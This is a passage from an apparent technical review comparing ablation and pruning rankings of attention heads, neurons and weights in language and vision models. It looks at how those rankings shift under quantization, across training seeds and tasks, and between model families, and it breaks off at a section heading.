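| Model | Format changed, web text | Format changed, long documents | Text changed, both BF16 | Both changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.619 | 0.659 | 0.545 | 0.447 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.789 | 0.889 | 0.360 | 0.360 |
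| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.793 | 0.733 | 0.825 | 0.793 |

Without any quantization, switching from web text to long documents replaced 16 of the 34 top heads in Qwen2.5-1.5B. Llama was the only model whose top heads changed more with the format than with the text, and the difference was slight.

The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of rounding the weights, because the arithmetic changed too. The original models computed in BF16 and the NF4 models in FP16, which is more precise, so some of the disagreement may come from rounding in the original models' arithmetic. Running the unquantized models in FP16 would separate the effect of the arithmetic from that of the rounded weights. Chen and colleagues also did not prune any heads, so it is unclear whether the changed selections would affect accuracy. Heads that swap places near the cut-off may be equally good candidates for pruning.

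### Circuit discovery at low precision

*Inherited Heads* (Das, 2026) ranks attention heads only in NF4. Das used the ranking to select 100 heads in each of three audio language models, then steered their attention towards one speaker in a recording. The models described that speaker in 91% to 99% of trials, so the ranking found useful heads for the NF4 models. Das did not repeat the ranking in BF16 and lists this as the study's first limitation, citing evidence that a circuit-discovery score on GPT-2 fell from 0.96 in 16 bits to 0.61 in 4 bits.

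Those figures come from *PAHQ* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) and do not describe ordinary 4-bit quantization. Wang and colleagues wanted to speed up ACDC, a method that searches for circuits by applying activation patching to the connections between components, one at a time, and removing those that barely affect the model's output. The score measures how well the result separates connections in a known circuit from the rest. Random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1.

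They tested several methods on indirect object identification, measuring changes in output by KL divergence and by the difference between the two names' logits:

| Method | Score, KL divergence | Score, logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| ACDC in FP32 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| ACDC with all weights and activations in 8 bits | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| ACDC with the tested head in FP32 and other heads in 8 bits | 0.96 | 0.94 |
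| Michel and colleagues' pruning score | 0.78 | 0.83 |

The 0.61 comes from a further test of the mixed method, which appears to keep the tested head in FP32 throughout. The scores were 0.61, 0.93 and 0.96 with the other heads in 4, 8 and 16 bits, respectively. Ordinary quantization is much worse, reducing the method to near chance even at 8 bits.

Wang and colleagues give two reasons for the failure. Differences too close to zero round to zero, and a small difference can disappear when the model adds it to a larger number. Their 8-bit floating-point format has three fraction bits, so the values it can represent between 8 and 16 are 1 apart, and adding 0.4 to 8 gives 8. Patching is especially vulnerable because it measures a small difference between two runs.

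Results from the mixed method suggest that lower precision disrupts the measurement before it changes the model much. With almost all of the heads in 8 bits, restoring precision to the one under test recovers nearly the whole ranking, so the important connections must be largely the same as before. In 4 bits, restoring that head's precision no longer works, probably because the later layers are too coarse to carry the difference to the output.

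The pruning score in the last row, a Taylor score apparently computed at full precision, recovered the circuit better than patching in 8 bits did. The same was true on two other tasks. A researcher who can only run patching in a low-precision format might therefore learn more from a full-precision gradient score, even though patching is more exact in principle. However, these results come from small models and from formats that also round activations, so they are weak evidence about models that store only their weights in NF4.

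### Influential neurons

Singh and Sajjad (2025), in *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs*, counted influential neurons in five models at three levels of precision. They scored neurons using integrated gradients, a method that averages gradients along a path from a baseline input to the real one. A neuron counted as influential if its score exceeded 80% of the highest score in its layer, for any input in a set of yes-or-no questions. The counts cover the first, middle and last blocks of each model:

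| Model | 16-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit (NF4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 966 | 1,154 | 1,104 |
| Llama-2-7B | 1,280 | 1,279 | 1,393 |
| Qwen-3B | 4,693 | 5,100 | 4,942 |
| Qwen-7B | 4,111 | 3,878 | 3,765 |
| Mistral-7B | 1,487 | 1,479 | 1,113 |

When the format changed from 16 to 4 bits, the count rose by between 5% and 14% in three models and fell by 8% and 25% in the other two. Nearly all of Mistral's decline was in the first block, where the count dropped from 513 to 142.

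These counts are poor evidence about rankings. Llama's 1,280 neurons in 16 bits and 1,279 in 8 bits could be the same neurons or mostly different ones, and Singh and Sajjad did not check. The count can also change while the ranking stays the same, because the threshold depends on the highest score. If the top neuron's score rises, the threshold rises too, and many other neurons can fall below it.

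### Weights that need more precision

Some quantization methods use a ranking to decide which weights to protect. Xiao, Sung and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Circuit Quantization*, keep about 0.35% of a model's weights in 16 bits and quantize the rest. They score each weight by

|W| · |∂L/∂W| · |W_quant − W|

where W_quant is the weight's value after quantization. The first two factors form a Taylor score for deleting the weight. The third is its rounding error, so the ranking depends on the target format by design.

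For example, take two weights of 0.57 and 0.65 with equal gradients, in a group whose largest weight is 1. Symmetric 4-bit codes include 0.571, so the first weight has almost no rounding error and the second scores about 50 times higher. Symmetric 3-bit codes are multiples of 1/3, so both weights round to 0.667. The first weight then has the larger error and scores about five times higher than the second.

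Xiao and colleagues tested how much each factor contributes by protecting the top weights under different scores. The table gives the accuracy of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on a broad multiple-choice exam, where the unquantized model scores 66.5%:

| Score used to choose the protected weights | 2-bit | 3-bit |
|---|---|---|
| Magnitude | 33.0% | 59.8% |
| Gradient | 42.7% | 62.1% |
| Magnitude × gradient | 47.9% | 63.3% |
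| Gradient × rounding error | 47.8% | 63.2% |
| All three | 49.2% | 63.9% |

The Taylor score in the third row does not depend on the target format, yet it did as well as the score that replaces magnitude with rounding error. Adding rounding error to the Taylor score gained only 1.3 points at 2 bits and 0.6 at 3 bits. A full-precision ranking therefore seems to be a good guide to which weights are important in a quantized model, even in very coarse formats. The researchers did not report how many weights the selections shared, so the sets may still differ considerably.

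Coarser formats also make the choice of calibration text more important. When Xiao and colleagues quantized the same model with GPTQ, calibrating on maths problems instead of web text raised accuracy on maths from 17.5% to 52.0% at 3 bits, but only from 72.5% to 72.6% at 8 bits. These results don't measure a ranking directly, but they suggest that a text sample that works for an 8-bit model may not work for a 3-bit one.

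Keeping important components at higher precision does not always help. Sathyanarayanan and Xu found that the damage 4-bit activations did to performance on a retrieval task passed through a few dozen attention heads, but keeping those heads in 8 bits did not repair the damage.

### Pruning before or after quantization

If quantization changes a ranking, pruning before quantization should remove different components than pruning after it. Harma and colleagues prove that quantizing before magnitude pruning can produce a larger error than the sum of the two steps' separate errors. For example, magnitude pruning that removes two of the four weights 7, 2.4, 1.6 and 0.3 will remove 1.6 and 0.3. If INT4 quantization first rounds the weights to 7, 2, 2 and 0, the middle two are tied, and pruning could remove the weight that was 2.4 instead of the one that was 1.6.

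- **Pruning first** deletes 1.6 and 0.3, then rounds 2.4 to 2. The total error is 1.6 + 0.3 + 0.4 = 2.3.
- **Quantizing first** may delete the weight that was 2.4 and keep the one that was 1.6. The total error is then 2.4 + 0.3 + 0.4 = 3.1.

Pruning alone has an error of 1.9 and quantization alone 1.1, which add up to 3.0. The combined error never exceeds this sum when pruning comes first, because pruning keeps the largest weight and so leaves the step size unchanged. It can exceed the sum when quantization comes first, and the most it can exceed the sum by grows with the step size and the number of deleted weights.

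Harma and colleagues then compared the two orders in experiments. These are perplexities for LLaMA-2-7B with half its weights removed by magnitude, where HBFP8 and HBFP6 are formats in which a block of numbers shares an exponent:

| Format | Quantized only | Pruned first | Quantized first |
|---|---|---|---|
| INT8 | 5.15 | 6.94 | 8.13 |
| HBFP8 | 5.12 | 6.32 | 9.86 |
| HBFP6 | 5.24 | 6.51 | 10.20 |

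Differences in deleted weights are unlikely to explain most of these gaps. HBFP8 on its own left perplexity at 5.12, the same as in FP32, so it is very unlikely to have altered the weights enough to raise perplexity from 6.32 to 9.86. The training also differed. When pruning came first, the researchers fine-tuned the pruned model in FP32 and quantized it at the end. When quantization came first, they applied both quantization and pruning at every fine-tuning step. In a fairer comparison, on OPT-125M without fine-tuning, pruning first also gave smaller errors in every layer.

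Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Prune-then-Quantize or Quantize-then-Prune?*, dispute that pruning should always come first. They argue that the step that does less damage should come first, so mild quantization should precede heavy pruning. In one experiment they removed 5% of a model and quantized both weights and activations. They used SparseGPT for single weights and SLEB for whole layers. SLEB chooses layers by removing them one at a time and measuring how well the model still predicts text, so its ranking is an ablation ranking. The table shows how much higher perplexity was when they quantized first:

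| Bits | SparseGPT (weights) | SLEB (layers) |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | −0.002 | 0 |
| 8 | −0.001 | 0 |
| 7 | 0.003 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.013 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.017 | 0.057 |
| 4 | 49.899 | 9.379 |

The zeros mean that SLEB removed the same layers in either order. Quantization down to 6 bits did not change its choice of layers, but quantization to 5 or 4 bits did. This is the clearest evidence that an ablation ranking can survive a change of format, but it covers only the lowest-ranked layers, since 5% of a language model of this kind is about two layers. The jump for SparseGPT at 4 bits is harder to interpret because SparseGPT also adjusts the weights it keeps.

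QuaRot, the quantization method in this experiment, rotates the weights before reducing the number of bits. The rotation spreads out extreme values by making each new weight a mixture of old ones. Rotating the pair (4, 0) by 45 degrees gives (2.83, 2.83), which removes the difference in magnitude. Kim and colleagues found that SparseGPT damaged LLaMA-3-8B much more after rotation than before it, partly because it made different deletions. A ranking of the original weights can't carry over to the rotated model because the new weights don't correspond individually to the old ones.

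### The combinations that researchers have measured

None of these studies ranks the same components by both ablation and a pruning criterion in more than one format. Each covers part of the question:

| Score | Components | Formats | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention to the first token | Heads | BF16, NF4 | Rankings and top-k sets |
| Activation patching | Connections | FP32, mixed and 8-bit | Recovery of a known circuit |
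| Integrated gradients | Neurons | 16, 8 and 4 bits | Number of influential neurons |
| Removal of single layers | Layers | 9 to 4 bits | Perplexity, and whether the deleted layers change |
| Magnitude | Weights | FP32, INT8 and block formats | Perplexity after pruning |

*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* combines ablation, head pruning and 4-bit weights, but selects the heads in FP32 and does not rank them again after quantization. It does show that a quantized head can be badly damaged without much effect on the output. In Pythia-410M, the researchers quantized ten retrieval heads to 4 bits with a deliberately poor choice of step size. The heads' direct contribution to the correct answer fell by 1.70 logits, but self-repair limited the fall in the model's preference for that answer to 0.54.

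## Are the same components critical in different models, training runs and tasks?

Quantization leaves every head in its place, so researchers can use a head's number to compare its score before and after. Head numbers don't correspond in this way between two separately trained models. A layer adds up the outputs of its heads, so swapping the weights of heads 5 and 9 doesn't change what the layer computes. A layer with 12 heads has about 479 million equivalent orderings, and there is no reason for two training runs to arrive at the same one. When *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* repeated its procedure on DistilGPT2, a smaller relative of GPT-2, the heads it found had different numbers from those in GPT-2 small, which would be expected whether or not the two models work in the same way.

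Researchers address this matching problem by pairing heads that attend to text in similar ways, by comparing relative depth (a head's layer divided by the number of layers), or by comparing heads with the same function. The problem doesn't arise when both models come from the same pretrained network, because fine-tuning leaves each head in its position.

The claim that the same components are critical can also mean several things. Critical heads might occupy the same positions, or at least the same depths. Heads with the same function might be critical wherever they are. Or importance might be equally concentrated, so each model depends on a few heads, even if those heads have nothing else in common. Evidence for one of these claims does not establish the others.

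### Copies trained from different starting weights

The largest study of retrained copies is by Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*. They trained 50 copies of each of 24 small language models with two, four or eight layers, and five copies of each of two versions of GPT-2 small. Copies of the same model differed only in their random seed. They then measured how reliably each head reappears:

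1. Run two copies on the same 100 prompts and record every head's attention pattern.
2. Take one head in the first copy and compute the cosine similarity between its pattern and that of each head in the same layer of the second copy, averaged over the prompts.
3. Keep the highest of these similarities.
4. Repeat this for all the other copies and average the results.

A head with a stability of 1 has an exact counterpart in every copy. In one eight-layer model, average stability was about 1.0 in the first layer but only 0.70 in the fifth. Other models showed the same dip, which was deeper in models with more layers. When Bali and colleagues allowed matches across layers, the best match for most heads was still at a similar depth, although heads in the middle layers often matched heads in neighbouring layers.

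A stability of 0.70 overstates how similar the heads are. The first token of a prompt can only attend to itself, so all heads agree there, and even two heads with nothing else in common have a similarity well above zero. For example, a head that spreads its attention evenly and a head that always attends to the current token have a similarity of 0.68 on a prompt of 5 tokens and 0.30 on one of 50. Taking the best of eight or more candidates raises the figure further. Bali and colleagues found that stability falls sharply as prompts get longer, probably partly because this baseline similarity also falls.

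Replacing the Adam optimiser with AdamW, which shrinks the weights slightly at every step, made heads more stable in the deeper models and hardly changed perplexity. Layers with larger query weights tended to have less stable heads. The correlation between a layer's average query norm and its stability was negative in all 18 models with at least four layers, ranging from −0.03 to −0.96. Magnitude pruning that ranks heads by the norm of their query weights, as Faumi and Sumanathilaka did for GPT-2, would therefore tend to keep heads from the layers where a retrained copy is least likely to contain a counterpart.

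Bali and colleagues also zeroed each head in one copy of each model and recorded the rise in perplexity. Within a layer, the correlation between a head's stability and this rise was small and noisy, but it tended to become more negative with depth. They conclude that unstable heads become more important in later layers. The evidence is weak, because with only eight heads in a layer, a correlation smaller than about 0.7 in either direction could plausibly be due to chance.

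The study did not ablate the matching heads in the other copies, so it can't show whether a head and its counterpart have similar ablation scores. Two heads with the same attention pattern may write different things to the residual stream, since the pattern does not depend on the head's own value and output matrices. A head can therefore have high stability even if its counterparts differ greatly from it in importance. Low stability may only mean that the copies divide the same work differently among their heads.

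### Fine-tuning the same model five times

Prasanna, Rogers and Rumshisky (2020), in *When BERT Plays the Lottery, All Tickets Are Winning*, fine-tuned BERT on nine language tasks, with five random seeds for each. This avoids the matching problem because every run started from the same pretrained weights, so head 5 of layer 3, for example, was the same head in each run.

They pruned each fine-tuned model in two ways, stopping when it could no longer maintain 90% of its original performance. One method repeatedly removed the smallest weights. The other removed heads and whole feed-forward blocks using Michel and colleagues' Taylor score, recomputed as pruning went on.

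Pruning by the Taylor score kept rather different heads from one seed to the next. Prasanna and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when several selections agree no more than expected by chance and 1 when they are identical. Kappa was between 0.15 and 0.32, depending on the task. If half of the heads survive in each run, these values correspond to a top-k overlap of about 0.40 to 0.49 between two runs, compared with 0.33 for random selections.

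Their explanation is that most heads had similarly low scores, so pruning could remove any of them with about equal success. Small random changes in the scores then determine which heads are removed. Interactions between components may add to the instability. When Prasanna and colleagues pruned only heads, 22% of the heads remained at the end, but when they also pruned feed-forward blocks, 49% did. So which heads are critical in a run depends on which other components have already been pruned.

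Some parts survived in all five runs. For most tasks, a network made only of these parts had 10% to 26% of BERT's weights and scored about 10 points lower on average. Some of these parts could have survived by chance, since 8% would survive all five runs if each run kept a random 60%. But the result is consistent with a model that has a small critical core and a large remainder whose ranking is nearly arbitrary.

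On a question-answering task, magnitude pruning removed more weights from the earlier layers, whereas the heads that survived pruning by Taylor score were mostly in the early and middle layers. Prasanna and colleagues don't report kappa for the magnitude masks, but it would probably be much higher than for the Taylor-score masks, because fine-tuning changes most of BERT's weights only slightly. A criterion can therefore be highly repeatable because it responds little to the task.

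### From one task to another

Within one model, an importance ranking often carries over to other texts and tasks, but only partly. Michel and colleagues found this for head ablations, and Chen and colleagues found it for attention to the first token. The heads that Prasanna and colleagues kept for different tasks overlapped more than expected by chance, but similar tasks did not share more heads. Two paraphrase tasks shared fewer heads with each other than one of them shared with a logical inference task.

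Small changes to a task have less effect on which components are critical. *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality* (Bhardia, Ramirez and colleagues, 2026) used activation patching to find the attention heads that Qwen2.5-3B uses to identify the larger of two numbers. The ten highest-scoring heads were the same for two-digit and four-digit numbers, and nine of them were in the top ten for eight-digit numbers.

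*Beyond Head Importance* (2026) ranked the heads of three video models on action recognition, then ablated them in the same order on other tasks. Removing the top-ranked heads first also lowered accuracy quickly on several of those tasks. This shows that some heads are useful across tasks, but not that ranking the heads on a new task would give the same order.

Whether the same attention heads matter across tasks may depend on what those heads do. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) studied language models that pick up a task from examples in the prompt, and found that the heads that help a model recognise the task were largely the same across datasets, while the heads that help it learn the correct answers varied substantially. Ablating the top 3% of recognition heads, chosen using film reviews, brought accuracy close to zero on three other datasets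 in three Llama models. The damage was similar but milder in two Qwen models, and in Yi-34B it affected a partly different set of datasets.

In Google's Gemma 4 31B, *Borrowed Geometry* (2026) found that ablating the same head did the most damage on both copying and binary addition. But on an associative recall task, retrained versions still worked without the heads that the study had identified as critical.

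### Different model families

Bhardia and colleagues repeated their number-comparison experiment in six models. Each prompt asked whether one four-digit number was greater than another, and the contrasting prompt swapped the two numbers. A head's score is the share of the difference between the two answers that returns when its activation from the "yes" prompt replaces the one from the "no" prompt. All six models answered at least 98% of the questions correctly. The last column below gives the top head's share of the combined score of the ten best heads:

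| Model | Layers | Top head (layer.head) | Relative depth | Score | Next head's score | Share of top ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 28 | 17.1 | 0.61 | 0.317 | 0.277 | 21% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 36 | 24.5 | 0.67 | 0.371 | 0.204 | 43% |
| Qwen3-4B | 36 | 22.5 | 0.61 | 0.332 | 0.168 | 32% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | 18.15 | 0.64 | 0.217 | 0.126 | 21% |
| Llama-3-8B | 32 | 15.4 | 0.47 | 0.232 | 0.090 | 34% |
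| Gemma-2-9B | 42 | 25.8 | 0.60 | 0.083 | 0.070 | 16% |

The top heads of the four Qwen models are at similar relative depths. Bhardia and colleagues conclude that the Qwen models share a localised mechanism, in which one or two heads write the answer into the residual stream, and that many heads share this role in Llama and Gemma.

The scores support this for Gemma but not for Llama, whose top head stands out from the rest more clearly than the top heads of Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen2.5-7B. Bhardia and colleagues also examined the residual stream just before the top head's layer. "Yes" and "no" prompts were already separate along its two main directions of variation in Llama and Gemma, but not in the Qwen models. Earlier components must therefore contribute in Llama and Gemma. They may also contribute in the Qwen models, where the information could lie along directions with less variation.

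Depth is a less reliable guide to which components are critical in other comparisons. Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B both have 32 layers, and *Pruning via Causal Attribution Preserves Reasoning Performance in Large Language Models* masked their heads one at a time on the same kinds of reasoning problems. In Llama, the largest effects came from heads in the first and last few layers and in layers 11 to 14. In Mistral, they came from heads in the first six layers, and effects varied less across the later layers.

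Heads with the same function can also differ in importance between models. All the models in *The Communication Map of a Transformer* have induction heads, and in four of them the five strongest mattered on their own. But ablating the top five removed only 3.6% of the gain from repeated text in GPT-2-large and 4.7% in GPT-2-medium, where other heads apparently compensate. If induction heads are critical in one model, they are therefore worth looking for in another, but removing the top five there may do little harm.

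Models also differ in how much of the importance is concentrated in a single head. Mishra scored heads by the loss on answer tokens. The effect was very small in all the models, but one head accounted for nearly all of it in each DeepSeek model, and that head had the same position in both. In the Qwen models of the same sizes, the top head accounted for only 26% and 60% of the effect.

### One head in Gemma-7B

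Mudarisov, Burtsev and colleagues (2026) report the most extreme concentration of damage in a single head, in *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention*. They zeroed the attention heads of several models one at a time and measured the next-token loss. In Gemma-7B, zeroing head 12 of the first layer raised the loss by 79.78, while zeroing the next most damaging of the model's 448 heads raised it by 1.68.

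A model that guessed at random among Gemma's 256,000 tokens would have a loss of about 12.5. The ablated model has a far higher loss, so it must be assigning almost no probability to the correct tokens. Much of this damage is probably what Li and Janson call spoofing, and replacing the head's output with its mean might do much less harm. Deleting the head would still cause the full damage.

An outlier this large makes averages misleading. Mudarisov and colleagues sort heads into three groups according to which tokens contribute most to their output, and this head belongs to a group of 144. It alone adds 0.55 to the group's mean ablation effect, while the median is close to zero. Their pruning method ranks the groups by mean effect, so one head can keep 143 others from being pruned even though most of them have little effect.

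Random pruning has the same problem. When Mudarisov and colleagues kept a random 75% of the heads, the loss rose by 113 to 233 if the critical head was removed, and mostly by 0.4 to 8.1 if it was kept. The average over a few random masks therefore depends mainly on how many of them remove this head.

A single outlier can dominate Pearson's correlation, which uses the scores themselves, but it barely affects rank correlation. Suppose a pruning criterion matches the ablation score of every head in Gemma-7B except this one, which it gives an average score and so ranks in the middle. Its rank correlation with ablation would be about 0.997, even though pruning half of the heads by this criterion could ruin the model. Its Pearson correlation would be close to 0. Now suppose another criterion gives this head an extreme score and orders the other 447 at random. Its Pearson correlation would be close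 to 1 and its rank correlation close to 0. With a head like this in the model, neither correlation is enough without also checking the top few components.

Mudarisov and colleagues dealt with the problem by keeping the head in every mask and leaving it out of the ranking. This makes their comparison of pruning methods fairer, but an engineer would have to find the head before doing the same. Mudarisov and colleagues used ablation to find it.

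### Whether the agreement itself carries over

A pruning criterion could match ablation within each model even if the rankings of components differed completely between models. That match would be enough for an engineer, who can recompute the criterion for every new model.

Mudarisov and colleagues provide a rare direct test. For three models and two kinds of text, they report rank correlations between the damage from zeroing a head and several measures of its attention. Two of these measures also serve as pruning criteria. Sok and colleagues remove the heads that attend most to the first token, and Choi and colleagues' score favours keeping heads with low entropy. For either criterion to agree with ablation, its correlation in this table should be negative:

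| Model | Heads | First-token attention, web text | First-token attention, Wikipedia | Entropy, web text | Entropy, Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 144 | −0.386 | −0.211 | −0.163 | −0.208 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 512 | −0.502 | −0.133 | 0.267 | 0.064 |
| Mistral-7B | 1,024 | −0.312 | −0.153 | 0.239 | 0.098 |

First-token attention agrees weakly to moderately with ablation in all three models. The agreement also depends on the text. In Llama, it fell from 0.50 on web text to 0.13 on Wikipedia, a larger difference than between any two models on the same text. Ablation scores may be noisier on Wikipedia, which would limit how closely any measure could agree with them, but Mudarisov and colleagues don't report how repeatable the scores are.

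The relationship between a head's attention entropy and its importance differs between models. In Gemma-2B, heads with concentrated attention tend to be slightly more important, as Choi and colleagues' criterion assumes, while in Llama and Mistral they tend to be less important. On web text, the positive correlations between entropy and importance in Llama (512 heads) and Mistral (1,024 heads) are too large to be chance. Choi and colleagues' combined score may still work on BERT, where they tested it, but pruning Llama-3.2-1B by the entropy part alone would tend to remove the wrong heads.

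Results from pruning experiments are also mixed. Pruning by Mishra's ablation ranking preserved much more accuracy than pruning by weight magnitude in all four models, but all four are Qwen models or derived from them. Mudarisov and colleagues compared magnitude with their own method, which ranks groups of heads by ablation and then ranks the heads within each group. In Llama-2-7B, their method did best when most heads remained, but magnitude and other simple scores could do better under heavy pruning. In Mistral-7B, even removing heads at random sometimes worked as well or better at intermediate pruning levels. Ranking groups first may have weakened their method, so these results don't show how ablation alone compares with magnitude.

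The random seed may also affect how well gradient and ablation scores agree. Their correlation varied widely among Ye's ten sorting models, although much of that spread could be noise. Bali and colleagues' 1,210 models would allow a better test. Their weights are public, and most of the models are small enough for a researcher to ablate every head in every copy and compute its Taylor score. The spread of the resulting correlations would show how much agreement can vary when only the seed changes.

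## Can one kind of score stand in for the other?

Two rankings can disagree about many components and still be equally useful. An engineer may only need to know whether pruning by ablation score leaves a better model than an ordinary pruning criterion does. A researcher may instead want to find the components behind a behaviour by pruning away everything else. Experiments have tested both approaches.

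### Pruning weights by head ablation

*Pruning via Causal Attribution Preserves Reasoning Performance in Large Language Models* introduces a method called Causal Attribution Pruning, or CAP. It deletes single weights but uses ablation to decide which heads to protect:

1. Take 128 examples from each of three benchmarks: grade-school maths (GSM8K), yes-or-no questions that require several facts (StrategyQA) and multiple-choice science questions (ARC-Challenge). Divide them into three subsets.
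2. Set one head's output to zero, measure the increase in loss on each subset, and take the median of the three. Repeat this for every head.
3. Rescale the results into factors from 1 for the least critical head to 10 for the most critical.
4. Multiply the size of each attention weight by its head's factor. For feed-forward weights, use the average factor of the heads in the same layer.
5. Rank all of these weights together and delete the lowest until the model reaches the target sparsity.

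A weight w in a head with ablation score Δ therefore scores

|w| · (1 + 9 · (Δ − Δ_min) / (Δ_max − Δ_min))

where Δ_min and Δ_max are the lowest and highest ablation scores in the model. A weight of 0.02 in the most critical head scores 0.2, which puts it above a weight of 0.15 in the least critical one.

Magnitude still strongly influences which weights CAP prunes. Weights in the same layer vary so much in size that even a factor of 10 can't protect the smallest weights in a critical head. The factors also depend on the most extreme head. In Gemma-7B, ablating one head does almost 50 times as much damage as ablating any other, so the second most critical head would get a factor of only about 1.2, and CAP would be almost the same as magnitude pruning outside the first head's layer.

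The researchers compared CAP with Wanda on the instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. The table gives accuracy in % and perplexity on Wikipedia text:

| Model | Sparsity | Method | Maths | Yes or no | Science | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0% | Intact | 79.5 | 69.5 | 81.1 | 6.23 |
| Llama | 10% | Wanda | 59.5 | 65.0 | 68.7 | 8.37 |
| Llama | 10% | CAP | 71.5 | 65.5 | 74.2 | 8.44 |
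| Llama | 20% | Wanda | 72.1 | 60.5 | 43.9 | 8.70 |
| Llama | 20% | CAP | 65.4 | 63.1 | 70.8 | 9.57 |
| Llama | 50% | Wanda | 1.7 | 51.7 | 8.5 | 55.6 |
| Llama | 50% | CAP | 0.5 | 6.9 | 30.1 | 428.2 |
| Mistral | 0% | Intact | 42.9 | 64.3 | 55.2 | 6.20 |
| Mistral | 10% | Wanda | 46.4 | 65.1 | 34.0 | 5.83 |
| Mistral | 10% | CAP | 45.7 | 65.3 | 34.2 | 5.85 |
| Mistral | 20% | Wanda | 43.6 | 63.8 | 34.9 | 5.89 |
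| Mistral | 20% | CAP | 44.4 | 64.8 | 33.4 | 5.93 |
| Mistral | 50% | Wanda | 11.5 | 49.5 | 44.7 | 9.82 |
| Mistral | 50% | CAP | 27.3 | 53.0 | 52.6 | 10.5 |

At 10% and 20% sparsity, CAP was more accurate than Wanda in nine of the 12 comparisons. However, the differences in Mistral were at most 1.5 points, and Wanda had the lower perplexity in both models at every sparsity. CAP's largest gain was in Llama on science questions at 20% sparsity, where it scored 70.8% and Wanda scored 43.9%. At the same sparsity, CAP did worse on maths, scoring 65.4% to Wanda's 72.1%.

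Some of these accuracies are hard to interpret. With Wanda, Llama did better on maths after losing 20% of its weights than after losing 10%. With CAP, Mistral's science score rose from 33.4% to 52.6% as sparsity went from 20% to 50%. The scoring uses only the last line of each response, which has to be in a fixed format, so a model gets no credit for correct reasoning if it formats the answer badly. This must have happened often in Llama at 50% sparsity, because CAP's 6.9% on yes-or-no questions is far below the 50% or so expected from guessing. Formatting could also explain part of the large gap on science questions.

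### What else differs between CAP and Wanda

Even if CAP clearly outperformed Wanda, that would not show that ablation was the reason, because the methods differ in other ways. CAP ranks weights across the whole model, whereas Wanda compares weights that feed the same output. The researchers calibrated both methods on the same data, but CAP also uses the correct answers, while Wanda uses only the sizes of the inputs. Which answer tokens count towards the loss may also matter, as Mishra found. When the researchers calibrated CAP on Wikipedia text instead, its perplexity was similar but its accuracy on maths and science tended to be lower. Some of CAP's advantage on these benchmarks may therefore come from fitting its scores to them.

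The comparison also lacks the most useful control, magnitude pruning. If every head had a factor of 1, CAP would delete the smallest weights in the model. Van der Ouderaa and colleagues found that this did little harm to Llama-2-7B even at 30% sparsity, so CAP's results at 10% and 20% may come more from the weights' magnitudes than from the ablation scores. Randomly shuffling the factors among the heads and pruning again would show how much the ablation scores add.

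Most of the weights don't have their own ablation score. About four fifths of the weights in Llama-3-8B's layers are in feed-forward blocks, where CAP uses only the average score of the layer's attention heads. The researchers attribute Llama's collapse at 50% sparsity to this. It can't be the whole explanation, because CAP treated Mistral's feed-forward weights the same way and beat Wanda on all three tasks.

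Removing whole heads in order of their ablation scores would be a purer test of the ranking. The researchers tried this during development and report, without giving figures, that it was brittle because accuracy fell sharply after they mistakenly removed a few critical heads.

### Greedy ablation and Taylor scores in vision models

In *Ensembling Pruned Attention Heads For Uncertainty-Aware Efficient Transformers*, Gabetni, Curci and colleagues (2025) compared an ablation ranking with a Taylor ranking by removing whole attention heads. They used a vision transformer with 144 heads on the image datasets ImageNet and CIFAR-100, and BERT on film reviews.

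Their ablation method, which they call circuit extraction, is greedy. At each step, it tests the removal of each remaining head and removes the one whose absence leaves the best validation score. This score is the average of accuracy and a measure of how well the model's confidence separates familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones. Removing 48 of 144 heads this way takes 5,784 evaluations. The Taylor method multiplies each query, key and value weight by its gradient and averages the absolute values over each head. It then removes the lowest-scoring heads from one layer at a time, recomputing the gradients after each layer.

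These are the accuracies (in %) before and after retraining:

| Task | Heads removed | Intact | Taylor, before | Ablation, before | Taylor, after | Ablation, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 48 | 80.67 | 66.46 | 73.61 | 80.68 | 80.22 |
| CIFAR-100 | about 24 | 92.15 | 86.52 | 91.15 | 91.59 | 91.67 |
| Film reviews | 72 | 92.55 | 90.60 | 91.74 | 92.43 | 92.78 |

Before retraining, ablation did better than Taylor on all three tasks. After retraining, Taylor was slightly ahead on ImageNet and slightly behind on the other two. The difference on film reviews was three of the 872 test examples. Retraining almost erased ablation's advantage, as Feng and colleagues' results would suggest.

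The effect on unfamiliar inputs lasted longer. The usual measure is the chance that a model is more confident about a random familiar input than a random unfamiliar one. After retraining, this chance was 85.7% for the ablation method and 84.4% for Taylor on ImageNet. On film reviews, it was 75.0% for the ablation method and 71.0% for Taylor. Retraining optimizes for accuracy, so it may restore accuracy no matter which heads were removed, without repairing other damage.

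The two methods removed very different heads. Gabetni and colleagues report an overlap of 25%, or 29% when the Taylor method ranked heads across all layers at once. These figures must refer to the removed heads, because any two sets of 96 surviving heads would share at least 48, a Jaccard overlap of at least a third. If the figures come from the ImageNet model, the agreement is close to that of two random rankings, which would give a Jaccard overlap of 20%, or 33% as a share of each set.

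The gap before retraining doesn't show that single-head ablation is better than a Taylor score. The ablation method rescores after every removal, so its scores account for redundancy between heads. It can also remove more heads from some layers than from others, while the Taylor method removes a fixed number from each layer. The Taylor method also ignores the output matrix, and because it sums absolute values, it gives a high score to a head whose weights have large but opposite effects. Michel and colleagues' Taylor score, which uses the gradient of the head's whole output, would have been a fairer comparison.

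### Finding a circuit by pruning

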